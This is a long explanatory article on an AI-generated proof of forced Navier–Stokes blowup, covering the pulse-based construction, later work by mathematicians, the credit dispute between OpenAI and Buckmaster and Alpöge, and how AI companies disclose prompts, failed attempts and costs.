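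If the small number h were zero, the vortex's radius and height would shrink at the same rate, as in the classic candidates for a singularity, which keep exactly the same shape as they shrink. Mathematicians had already ruled out large classes of such flows when no force acts, as Lei and Ren (2026) recall in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*. With h above zero, rotation grows stronger relative to friction as the vortex collapses, although friction still competes with the inward flow.

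Producing a flow that blows up under some force is easy, since one can choose any flow and define f as whatever makes the equation balance. The difficulty is to keep f smooth. The toy equation shows what has to happen. Add a force to obtain y′ = y² + f, and choose y = 1/(1 − t) + (1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. Then

y′ = 1/(1 − t)² − 1

y² = 1/(1 − t)² + 2 + (1 − t)²

Both expressions become infinite, but their infinite parts cancel in the force, which is their difference, f = −3 − (1 − t)², and is smooth. In the fluid, the terms for acceleration, pressure and friction must cancel in this way at every point, and so must all their derivatives.

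The vortex alone does not achieve this. Its core and the calm outer flow can each balance without a singular force, but the ring-shaped region between them has a momentum deficit that grows without bound. OpenAI fills the deficit with pulses, short-lived waves that circle the axis. A pulse makes fluid rotate faster than average where it pushes the fluid outward and slower where it pushes it inward, and both effects increase the outward transport of angular momentum. The velocities in a pulse average to zero around the ring, but their product does not, just as cos θ averages to zero over a full circle but cos² θ averages to one half.

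An exponentially small force starts each pulse, and the shear around the vortex amplifies the pulse. The same shear gradually shortens the wavelength until friction damps out the pulse. Each pulse therefore acts only in a limited place and time and leaves almost nothing behind.

Doubling a pulse's strength quadruples the momentum it transports, but changing the strength cannot reverse the direction of transport. The proof uses two families of pulses, so together they can transport momentum only in directions between their own. The vortex must be shaped so that its deficit always falls within this range.

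The remaining errors can point in any direction. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026), the second part of the readable account, explains how the proof corrects them. The proof keeps the main pulses fixed and adds much smaller ones with the same pattern. If a is the strength of a main pulse and b that of a small one, their combined effect is (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b². The 2ab term makes the correction, since it can be positive or negative depending on b. The b² term is a smaller error for the next round. Repeated rounds reduce the remainder until it vanishes faster than any power of the distance from the singularity, so the force is smooth even at time 1.

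### How much came from earlier work?

The history section OpenAI wrote for the proof doesn't mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. It mentions Tao, who had constructed a blowup for an averaged version of Navier–Stokes, and Buckmaster, who proved with Vlad Vicol that generalized solutions need not be unique. Buckmaster and Vicol used convex integration, a method of building solutions from successive oscillations.

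The omission is easier to defend for Navier–Stokes than it would be for Euler. In the Córdoba–Martínez-Zoroa line of work, according to Lei and Ren's comparison, the flow created by earlier layers of waves makes each new layer grow. In OpenAI's construction, the collapsing vortex produces the blowup, and the pulses provide momentum transport that the vortex lacks. The nearest precedents for the pulses are convex integration, in which oscillations also supply a missing average effect, and older studies of how short waves grow on a background flow. OpenAI's combination adds a restriction, because the pulses have to follow the dynamics of the vortex and their form cannot be chosen freely.

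The programme may still have had an indirect influence. OpenAI gave the Euler solution to the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes, and both proofs use an existing flow to amplify small waves. The successful proof's use of a force is weaker evidence of borrowing, because OpenAI had suggested all four versions of the problem to different groups of agents. The company acknowledged that Alpöge and Buckmaster had priority on forced Euler, but said that its own proofs differed significantly from theirs. Judging by the published mathematics, that claim of difference is convincing for Navier–Stokes, but the unforced Euler proof owes its general strategy to years of earlier work by people, however the ideas reached the agents.

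### What specialists have learned since

On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result by a significant margin the most important proof an AI model had found, if it held up. The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the proof from the start, but understanding it took more work. OpenAI's paper is about 165 pages long. The first part of Lei and Ren's account is longer, and the second part adds about a hundred pages.

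Lei and Ren call OpenAI's work "a major advance" and claim no original mathematical contribution of their own, but they changed the presentation. They use a new linear model to explain why the inner core has the form it does. In the second part, they match the pulses to the whole momentum deficit at once, whereas OpenAI had first matched only its leading part. They also reconstruct the pressure once in each round of corrections, skipping OpenAI's intermediate reconstructions. Mathematicians ordinarily rework a new proof in this way to understand it, and here that began within weeks.

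Other mathematicians used the solution as a component. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) start from any smooth flow, clear a small region in which the fluid is at rest, and insert a tiny copy of OpenAI's blowup. The two motions never touch, so they don't interfere. Shrinking the blowup by a factor of λ multiplies the size of the extra force needed by λ^(s − 1/2), where s is the number of derivatives that the measure of force takes into account (it need not be a whole number). As the blowup shrinks, the extra force therefore goes to zero exactly when s is below 1/2. At least for a fluid that starts from rest, forces that cause blowup lie arbitrarily close to every smooth force when s is below 1/2, but not otherwise.

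Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) show how much the construction depends on its force. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, they consider analytic forces, meaning forces whose values in any small region determine them everywhere. A force of zero is analytic. OpenAI's flow has perfect rotational symmetry in a small core around the singular point. If the force were analytic, the velocity would be too, and the symmetry of the core would extend to the whole surrounding region. They prove that a symmetric flow with the growth rates of OpenAI's vortex cannot blow up. The construction therefore needs the pulses, which break the symmetry outside the core, and nobody can make it unforced simply by letting its force vanish near the singularity.

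The theorem did not rule out a different kind of unforced blowup, and examples were soon found for related equations. By October, *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) had proved blowup without a force for the porous medium equation, the simplest of the three systems that Alpöge and Buckmaster had treated with a force in September.

### The unforced case and the prize

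On 20 November, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed new results in decreasing order of how "digested" they were, or how well mathematicians had absorbed them. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu's human-readable, Lean-checked proof of unforced Euler blowup came first, followed by the unforced Navier–Stokes singularity, which Alpöge and Buckmaster had obtained "again with heavy AI usage". The unforced Navier–Stokes problem had therefore stopped being open less than eleven weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

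These developments count against the strongest form of Tao's fear, that an AI-generated solution would spoil Navier–Stokes as a source of further advances. People found new theorems in and around OpenAI's proof within weeks. But they had unusual reasons to study it, because the problem was famous and the proof had been checked in Lean, so they knew they wouldn't waste effort on a false one. A less famous problem might not attract researchers like Lei and Ren. And since AI did much of the work on the unforced results, we can't judge from the pace of progress how much of it people have understood.

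The Clay Mathematics Institute has not declared the problem solved, and its two-year wait after publication rules out an award before the autumn of 2028. OpenAI's proof establishes statements C and D. Either one is enough under Fefferman's terms, even without a result for the equations with no external force. If the institute considers an award, it will also have to weigh earlier work, such as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

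## Was there a race between OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI began its work on Navier–Stokes after hearing a rumour that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium Prize problem. The rumour was wrong, and probably grew out of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work on the related Euler equations. Alpöge works at Anthropic, but Buckmaster says that neither man's employer was involved. OpenAI was therefore competing with Anthropic in September 2026, but there is much less evidence that Anthropic was competing with it.

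### The order of events

Alpöge and Buckmaster made slow progress for most of a year before a breakthrough in August. Most of the dates below come from only one side, but the two sides do not contradict each other about the order of events.

| Date (2026) | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Alpöge and Buckmaster obtain blowup with a smooth force for the Boussinesq and Euler equations | Buckmaster |
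| 22 August | Lean confirms their proof | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training the internal model that later solves Navier–Stokes | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that somebody has solved two Millennium Prize problems, and sets its model to work on all the open ones | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours | Buckmaster |
| 4 September | OpenAI asks Buckmaster to meet that day; he proposes the following week | Buckmaster |
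| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find a proof of forced Navier–Stokes blowup | OpenAI |
| 6 September | Lean confirms OpenAI's proof, and OpenAI speaks to Buckmaster twice | Both |
| 7 September, late | Buckmaster publishes the pair's three results and a four-page statement about the dispute | Public record |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof | Public record |

Reports differ on the date of Buckmaster's statement, probably because of time zones. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's announcement came 12 hours after his, and OpenAI (2026) posted about its proof on X at 5:20 p.m. UTC on 8 September. Buckmaster therefore published at around 10 p.m. on 7 September in California, when it was already 8 September in New York.

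In his email of 3 September, Buckmaster wrote that a rumour about Anthropic probably referred to him. He said the work was a personal collaboration and that he and Alpöge would post it shortly. By his account, the OpenAI mathematician replied the same day that details would help the two sides avoid competing, and offered computing power. Buckmaster gave no details and asked to talk the following week.

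This email cannot have started OpenAI's effort. The agents finished on 5 September after about 88 hours, so the first began no later than the morning of 2 September. But the email may have arrived before the largest part of the effort. OpenAI says it moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes only after its system had solved the unforced Euler problem, which took about 50 hours. That leaves at most 38 hours for the concentrated work, so the move came on 3 September or later. By the end of 3 September, one of OpenAI's mathematicians knew that two outsiders were about to publish something, but did not know what it was.

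In its published account, OpenAI says it contacted the pair after the Lean check on 6 September, but it doesn't mention these earlier exchanges. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports another earlier exchange. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, says that Alpöge contacted an OpenAI employee unprompted on the Wednesday, apparently 2 September.

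### What OpenAI had heard

Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, tried to trace the rumour and posted the results, which eChai reproduces. He had first heard, at third hand from an OpenAI employee, that Anthropic had solved one Millennium Prize problem. On the Wednesday another friend at OpenAI told him it was two, then said this version was garbled. None of the OpenAI employees spreading the story could name a source outside the company. But the rumour did spread more widely. Buckmaster heard it from a colleague in New York, who had heard it from an analyst in Britain.

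Glazer later learned that the original rumour was that Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture "true". For Navier–Stokes, this would presumably mean that flows always stay smooth, the opposite of what Alpöge and Buckmaster were trying to show. OpenAI could have inferred from that rumour that the problem was within reach of AI, but it would have led the company's agents towards the wrong answer.

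Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had heard more than that. He says Alpöge had received tips that somebody had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. The pair were working on the versions of the problem that allow a smooth force, and Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else who was. He wrote that it was "a bright red flag" when OpenAI told him its proof used a force. But OpenAI says it gave its agents all four versions of the problem, in which case it didn't have to guess which one was promising.

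An anonymous Belgian mathematician's essay, *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), distinguishes three possibilities. OpenAI could have used the pair's confidential drafts, which would be a serious breach. It could have found a similar method independently, which would be legitimate. Or it could have learned indirectly that a particular strategy was promising and put thousands of agents on it. The essay treats the third case as a question of fairness, because few academics could match that effort. The dates are compatible with all three. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI used the drafts, and Buckmaster wrote that he was not accusing anyone.

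The most widely read version of the rumour came too late to have prompted OpenAI. Andrew Curran, who writes about AI for a large audience, "predicted" on X that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes, and his post drew 3.4 million views over a weekend. Glazer places the post after Tao's thread of 3 September, when OpenAI's agents had already been running for at least a day. Tao's thread seems to have fed the speculation, because some readers took its hypothetical AI solution to Navier–Stokes as a hint. He had to add that he was "not aware of any significant developments". He also complained about what is lost when a productive problem becomes "a mere viral social media post".

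### The calls of 6 September

In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck said that an internal model had proved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input". He offered to share everything, including the prompts, and promised the pair "all the academic accolades". Alpöge asked which theorem OpenAI had proved. Bubeck and another OpenAI mathematician then spoke to Buckmaster twice that afternoon, without Alpöge. Bubeck says he was surprised to learn from Buckmaster that the pair had solved Euler and not Navier–Stokes.

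The table shows what each side has said about those conversations. The first column is based on Buckmaster's statement and a post by Alpöge. The second is based on OpenAI's own account and on public posts by Bubeck and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

| Point | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI's side |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI offered | The pair publish Euler and OpenAI publishes Navier–Stokes a day later; or, after publishing Euler, Buckmaster alone writes up OpenAI's proof and acknowledges the model | A joint announcement recognising the pair's priority; after learning what they had proved, a chance to go first, support for awarding them the prize, and lead authorship of a rewrite for Buckmaster |
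| Alpöge's authorship | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed | Bubeck "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from his own work |
| Human input | The claim of very little input proved untrue during the call | OpenAI's team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not contribute meaningfully to the mathematics |
| The career remark | "Why would you ruin your career?", after Buckmaster said he would go public | Bubeck asked why anyone would risk a career over unfounded accusations; he apologised, and says he took it back at once |
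| Alpöge's absence | Alpöge wanted OpenAI to talk to Buckmaster | Alpöge refused repeated requests to attend |

Buckmaster's and Bubeck's accounts of authorship could both be true, because they concern different papers. Buckmaster says that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed while they were discussing a paper about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Bubeck denies trying to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work. He agrees that Alpöge's employer was the obstacle, and quotes himself as saying that "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee".

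Bubeck gave two reasons for this. He thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He had also wanted to let the pair use OpenAI's internal model to try to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but did not know how to give a competitor's employee access. The second reason is stronger, because an unreleased model is a trade secret. The Belgian essay argues that working for a competitor is not a scientific reason to deny a collaborator authorship. Neither Buckmaster nor Alpöge had helped produce OpenAI's proof, so neither had an ordinary claim to be its author. But if rewriting the proof qualified Buckmaster for authorship, it is hard to see why it would not have qualified Alpöge too.

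Alpöge's own complaint was narrower. In the post that eChai reproduces, he wrote that he would have been glad to collaborate and did not care about authorship of the Navier–Stokes step, but was put off by overhearing that "a millennium prize was offered if i'd just be removed from the paper". OpenAI could not have awarded the prize, because only the Clay Mathematics Institute can. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI instead offered to say publicly that the pair deserved it.

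The sides disagree most sharply about tone. Buckmaster says that after the remark about his career, he was told that the speaker did not have to "be nice" if Buckmaster didn't want that. Bubeck says he faced "a litany of slander" and a threat to go to the press. He apologized for the career remark, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words". Altman wrote that Bubeck and his colleagues had acted "with integrity and generosity throughout". Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told reporters he was "a little disappointed with the allegations", and that Buckmaster called for an independent investigation into how OpenAI's work began. TNW noted that no independent process had tested either account.

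### OpenAI's part in the contest

OpenAI has admitted that rumours about a competitor prompted its effort. Altman wrote that Anthropic's models were rumoured to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, and that "we were curious if ours could do it too". OpenAI also cited a sudden improvement in its new model, which it would presumably have wanted to test on hard problems anyway. The rumour may have influenced when OpenAI ran the test and which problems it chose more than whether it ran one.

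OpenAI executives said the effort cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. They also said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, Live Science reported. Willison reached the same figure by applying the public rate for GPT-6 Astra to the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents produced across all the problems. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost about $6.5 million. All of these sums exceed the $1 million prize.

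OpenAI gained a demonstration of its model. It wrote that it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, and Willison concluded that the company had seen a chance to show off its latest model "without thinking too hard about the optics". This would also explain why Bubeck could offer the academic credit to other people, since OpenAI could give up priority and even the prize and still have shown what its model could do.

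Mathematicians had already complained about how OpenAI promoted its results. In August, after the company announced ten results from its Astra model, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that OpenAI was "running roughshod over the work of others". Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge complained of a "big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible". OpenAI promised updates in line with academic practice. Competition for attention predates the rumour about Anthropic, but the rumour seems to have intensified it.

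### Anthropic's part

Buckmaster says his work with Alpöge was purely personal, and that they had no agreement with either employer, neither of which was officially involved. He paid for his group's tools from his research funds, including a large bill to OpenAI. The pair used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and near the end they used OpenAI's Astra model to write up and audit their arguments. OpenAI's products therefore contributed to a result that its staff took for a triumph of Anthropic's models.

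Bubeck did not accept that Alpöge was acting as an independent academic. He says the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models on their Euler proof, and that Alpöge's posts on X made the work look at least partly like an Anthropic effort. He felt he was negotiating with Anthropic by proxy. If the pair did use unreleased models, Anthropic gave them something other mathematicians could not buy. This would qualify the description "purely personal", but it would not show that Anthropic chose the problem, directed the work or tried to beat OpenAI to a solution. Alpöge described his side of it as "mostly me and claude having a good time" in a corner.

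Anthropic appears to have issued no company statement about the dispute, but at least one employee joked about it online. When Noam Brown of OpenAI posted that Bubeck was "a really sweet guy" whose "week long collaboration" had worked out, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic replied within minutes with almost the same post, changing the name to Alpöge's and the week to a year. The exchange shows that staff at both companies saw two camps, but one researcher's joke is weak evidence of what Anthropic's management had been doing.

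Anthropic was certainly competing in mathematics more broadly. Its *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, describes how a member of staff told Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". Claude failed, but raised the proportion of the zeta function's zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that this took a day and a half, about 60 subagents and 31 million output tokens. OpenAI used about 4,000 times as many tokens on Navier–Stokes a few weeks later. In early September, while the rumour was spreading, Anthropic also announced a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Glazer noted that people took this as a further sign that something bigger was coming.

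Gizmodo called the affair a new kind of scientific arms race. An arms race needs two sides that respond to each other, and for Navier–Stokes only OpenAI's response is documented. OpenAI hurried to match an achievement that Anthropic had not made, and the closest it had to an opponent was a pair of mathematicians, one of whom was paying for OpenAI's tools.

Those two did then have to hurry. They had wanted to spend weeks turning the machine-written proof into something readable, and on 3 September Buckmaster told OpenAI that they had decided against rushing out a Lean certificate with an unpolished paper. Four days later the pair published anyway, and Buckmaster called the Euler paper "AI slop" and apologised for it. The competition therefore immediately harmed the part of the work Tao cares about most, making the proof readable, although the pair and Matei Coiculescu had produced a readable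 account of an unforced Euler blowup by November.

A third group may have felt the pressure too. Within three hours of Buckmaster's post, Anima Anandkumar of the California Institute of Technology announced that her team had used a neural network to find a stable singularity for the unforced Euler equations, and mentioned that they had just seen his announcement. Tao pointed out that the team had not yet rigorously proved stability, and that doing so might take enormous further effort. The timing suggests that Buckmaster's post prompted the team to announce at this stage, though it might have done so anyway.

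The pair had extended research by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Córdoba, who was not on any of the competing teams, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, "We're a little bit in shock". Tao proposed that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight rather than the first to announce a solution.

### Later announcements

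The two companies' mathematical successes had begun to alternate well before September. Smithsonian Magazine notes that earlier in 2026 an OpenAI model had solved an Erdős problem from 1946, and that Alpöge had used Claude to settle another decades-old question, the Jacobian conjecture. If both companies' models are improving at about the same speed, both will solve famous problems in quick succession even if neither company pays attention to the other, so the sequence alone doesn't show that they were responding to each other. To show that rivalry shaped an announcement, we would need evidence about why a company chose a problem or why it published when it did.

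The best later test is the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community has verified the proof. Anthropic's staff had set Claude to work on the problem by August, so the choice was not, or not only, a reaction to September's events. OpenAI had also included it in its September effort, which covered every open Millennium Prize problem. Both companies would naturally have wanted to solve the most famous problem in mathematics.

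The timing does show a different kind of commercial influence. Alpöge made the discovery late on Sunday 15 November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). He messaged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to ask about "my ability to announce", because the company was about to go public. The offering raised $81 billion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Alpöge announced the proof the next day. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

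Someone who mainly wanted to beat OpenAI would hardly have waited five days, particularly after 10,000 agents had been set to work in September on the strength of a mere rumour. The stock market debut evidently mattered more. In September, Buckmaster had described a collaboration in which neither employer was involved, yet two months later Alpöge thought he needed to ask Amodei, his chief executive, before announcing a proof. The projects were different, and the share sale was unusual. Still, Bubeck's earlier doubt about whether an Anthropic employee working with Claude could be wholly independent now looks more reasonable than it did at the time.

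Alpöge and Buckmaster had reason to continue their work whatever their rivals did. Buckmaster had already written in September, before OpenAI published anything, that it suggested a path to the unforced Euler problem. Their unforced Navier–Stokes singularity, which Tao reported on the day of the Riemann announcement, could still look like a response to OpenAI.

The Riemann proof also built on a result OpenAI had published. Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's main competitor, wrote that he had combined two ideas from a simpler setting, one of them "already new and shocking". His timeline, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, begins on 6 October with OpenAI's announcement of a result on Stepanov determinants and ends on 16 November with a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

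## What do AI companies disclose about how their proofs were found?

OpenAI's dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge depended partly on facts that the company's own records could settle, such as what its researchers told the agents and when. Such records would also help mathematicians by showing how to get a proof out of an AI system and which problems the system fails on. Tao accused AI companies of refusing to disclose either. On the same day, OpenAI published a fairly detailed summary of its search for the Navier–Stokes proof, but left out the agents' prompts, their messages and the failed attempts. OpenAI disclosed more in October, while Anthropic's record on disclosure is mixed.

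### Five things a company can publish

A proof and its formalization help show that a theorem is true, but mathematicians need the prompts, the failed attempts and information about the model to learn how the company found the proof.

| What a company can publish | What mathematicians could learn or check |
|---|---|
| The proof, written for people | Whether the argument works, which ideas it uses and whether it credits earlier work |
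| The formalization | Whether the formal statement follows from the axioms, without having to trust the author |
| The prompts and other human guidance | How much people contributed, and how others might get similar results |
| The failed attempts | How often the system succeeds, and which problems resist it |
| The model, its computing cost and its training data | Whether others could repeat or afford the work, and whether the model had already seen the key idea |

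A company can publish a paper and a formalization that don't quite agree. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares an estimate in Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean version and concludes that Lean proves a weaker statement. The final theorem can still be correct, because Lean checks the chain of formal statements and never uses the printed text. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the printed estimate has to check it separately. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports a similar problem with OpenAI's written proofs. OSVerify, an open-source checking tool from Liu's group, found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked in each of 11 of the company's preprints.

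Somebody also has to check that the formalization's statement matches the paper's, and that the Lean files don't assume a claim as an axiom instead of proving it. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so such an assumption is easy to detect. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes files were public, so anyone could attempt both checks. As of 20 September, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) had found no announcement that anyone outside the company had completed them.

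Training data matters because an answer that looks like a discovery may have been recalled from it. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems. Liu notes that one of these problems, number 397, was a question from China's 2012 Olympiad team selection test. Without access to the training data, outsiders can't tell whether the model had seen a solution.

### OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes search

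OpenAI used a system of agents that could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. It divided the agents into groups whose members could exchange messages, and gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups worked on versions A and B, and others on C and D.

After nearly 100 agents had solved the unforced Euler problem, the researchers gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. They switched to a further trained version of the model when one became available. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After some time, they used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from every group, then passed those insights on in follow-up prompts.

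The group of about 10,000 agents that found the proof received this kind of guidance. The search took 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The agents used 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes.

These figures show the scale of the search but little of its content. If each page of the 165-page paper holds about 1,000 tokens, the agents wrote roughly 800,000 times as much text as the paper contains. Nobody could read all of it, but other AI systems could search it, much as Codex did for OpenAI.

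OpenAI doesn't say which version of the problem the successful group started from. Buckmaster had found it suspicious that the proof used a force, as his own work did. The group's messages would show when its agents first tried a force, what led them to it, and whether they had read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers in their copy of the internet. OpenAI does not appear to have since published the prompts or the messages.

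OpenAI also published almost nothing about the agents' work outside Navier–Stokes, which produced more than half of their 300 billion tokens. Apart from the Euler proof, the announcement doesn't describe the results of that work, even for the other five Millennium problems. Those attempts would be weak evidence of what AI can't do, because OpenAI moved the agents off those problems before the effort ended. But the agents may have found partial results or ruled out approaches, and specialists could have used either.

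The cost is also uncertain. OpenAI's executives said only that it was "millions of dollars". *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an outside guess that OpenAI's own computing cost was near $1 million, while *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* cites an estimate of $22 million for a customer paying retail prices. The figures differ so much partly because retail prices cover more than computing, and partly because an unreleased model has no price.

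### How much did people contribute?

Buckmaster disputes Bubeck's claim of "very little human input". He says that on the calls of 6 September, OpenAI showed him a prompt and told him that the model had simply received the problem statement. He says the account then changed as colleagues sent Bubeck corrections over the company's internal chat. According to Buckmaster, the revised account was that a whole team had worked on the problem and tried several things. The team had begun with the unforced problem and had set the model on easier questions first, and somebody had asked Codex to write the prompt that Buckmaster saw.

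OpenAI confirmed much of this in its announcement two days later, writing that researchers chose the problems, assigned the versions, moved the agents and supplied the Euler solution. Quanta Magazine described the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, while Smithsonian Magazine wrote that they worked "largely autonomously". Both descriptions can be accurate if the researchers managed the search and the agents did the mathematics. In that case, Bubeck's phrase is fair if he meant ideas about fluids, but misleading if Alpöge took it to mean that nobody had directed the agents.

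The pooling of insights is harder to classify, because deciding which half-finished arguments are worth pursuing takes mathematical judgment, and a good choice can save months of work. OpenAI says it used Codex to consolidate the insights, and that the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. If a researcher recognized a promising route and told the agents to follow it, that person contributed to the proof, but if Codex made the selection unaided, the researchers contributed mostly logistics. The prompts and the Codex summaries would probably show which happened.

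The paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* objects that readers can't tell from this where the strategy came from, or what the company's researchers did and what the agents did. The essay argues that somebody selected the relevant outputs and somebody decided on the theorem's final form.

Traditional rules of authorship don't fit the case well either. In mathematics, authors should understand their paper's argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. AGMAI, an independent group of nine prominent researchers formed after OpenAI approached some of them for advice, restates this norm in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). OpenAI's team said it had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so by this norm its members may have been right not to sign the paper. They could still have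 added a statement of who did what, which would have met most of the essay's objection. In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, again with no human authors.

### The case for publishing failures

Suppose a company announces that its model has solved ten open problems. If the model tried 12 problems in total, a mathematician might reasonably expect it to solve the next one she gives it, but if it tried 500, she should expect it to fail. She can't tell how many it tried by reading the ten proofs, because they are the same in both cases.

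When OpenAI announced ten results on 1 August, Willison noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without reaching a solution. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour from the blog Galois Representations that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems to get their 10 solutions", which would be a success rate of about 2 percent. The rumour may be wrong, but OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing the number of problems it tried.

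OpenAI said in October that it had set its model about 4,000 problems. The 722 manuscripts covered 372 of them, or about 9 percent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 and special cases for another 27 percent, so it claimed full solutions for about 6 percent of the 4,000. They contrast the 9 percent with a rate of 45 percent from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A success rate depends heavily on which problems the company chose and how long it let the model work, so it means little without that information. AGMAI therefore asks companies to explain how they chose the problems and say how many comparable ones the model failed to solve.

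A list of the problems the model failed to solve would be more useful than a count. A number theorist can use a count to judge how reliable the model is on average, but she would need a list to find out whether anyone has tried it on her problem. A record of the attempts would be better still, because a bare "not solved" leaves out the partial results and obstacles that people usually report when they fail.

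Even a good list would need careful reading, because a failure depends on the whole setup, not just the model. Liu describes an attempt to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known result in algebraic geometry. GPT-6 Astra failed even with expert guidance, but found a proof in 20 hours, without help, when it ran inside Pharos, a system from Liu's group that coordinates agents. So a company that reports a failure should say how long the model worked and with what tools. Other companies might also use a list of unsolved problems to choose targets, although they can already find plenty in the literature.

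Outsiders can measure a model's failure rate when the model is public. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) evaluates language models on randomly sampled conjectures, so its results aren't limited to successes a company chose to report. Researchers can't do this with an unreleased model, such as the one that solved Navier–Stokes, so the public depends on the company's own figures.

### How other releases compare

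AI companies had published failures before Tao accused them of refusing to. The table covers seven releases from 2026, with a judgment on whether "refusal" fits each.

| Release | Information about the search | Failed attempts | Does "refusal" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, First Proof challenge (February) | Outline of human help | Attempts at all ten problems, including wrong ones | No |
| Google DeepMind, Erdős problems (February) | General method of the agent | 4 solved out of 700 studied | No |
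| OpenAI, ten results (1 August) | Token cost and walkthroughs, but no prompts | No count | Largely |
| Anthropic, zeros of the zeta function (10 August) | Opening instruction to Claude | Disclosed that Claude had not proved the Riemann hypothesis | No |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes (8 September) | Summary of the search, with time and tokens, but no prompts | Nothing on the other Millennium problems | Yes, for prompts and failures |
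| OpenAI, 722 manuscripts (6 October) | Average computing used, and details for ten results | Count of problems tried | In part |
| Alpöge with Claude, Riemann hypothesis (20 November) | Short explanatory note | Apparently none with the release | In part |

OpenAI was more open about its failures in February than in September. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company published its attempts at all ten First Proof problems and acknowledged that one it had been confident about was wrong. OpenAI also described the human help. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*, the staff suggested no proof strategies but had experts review the output and asked the model to expand on some answers. However, First Proof had a public list of ten questions and a one-week deadline, so readers would have noticed any missing answers. OpenAI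 had no such constraint when it chose its own problems.

In May, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, the company had outside mathematicians check the proof. They also wrote a companion paper explaining the argument. OpenAI said that the model was a general-purpose one and that nobody had aimed it at this problem in particular. Readers have to rely on OpenAI for an account of how the model found the proof.

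OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people prepared the manuscripts for the ten August results with the model, which then formalized each argument. It says the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000, although Willison took this to be the limit for each problem. OpenAI also released a document in which the model reconstructs how each proof was developed, using reasoning records that the company kept private. Willison called this "a decent level of transparency" but asked for the prompts. A reconstruction can make a proof easier to follow, but the model may leave out wrong turns or make the route look more direct than it was, and readers can't check it without the original records.

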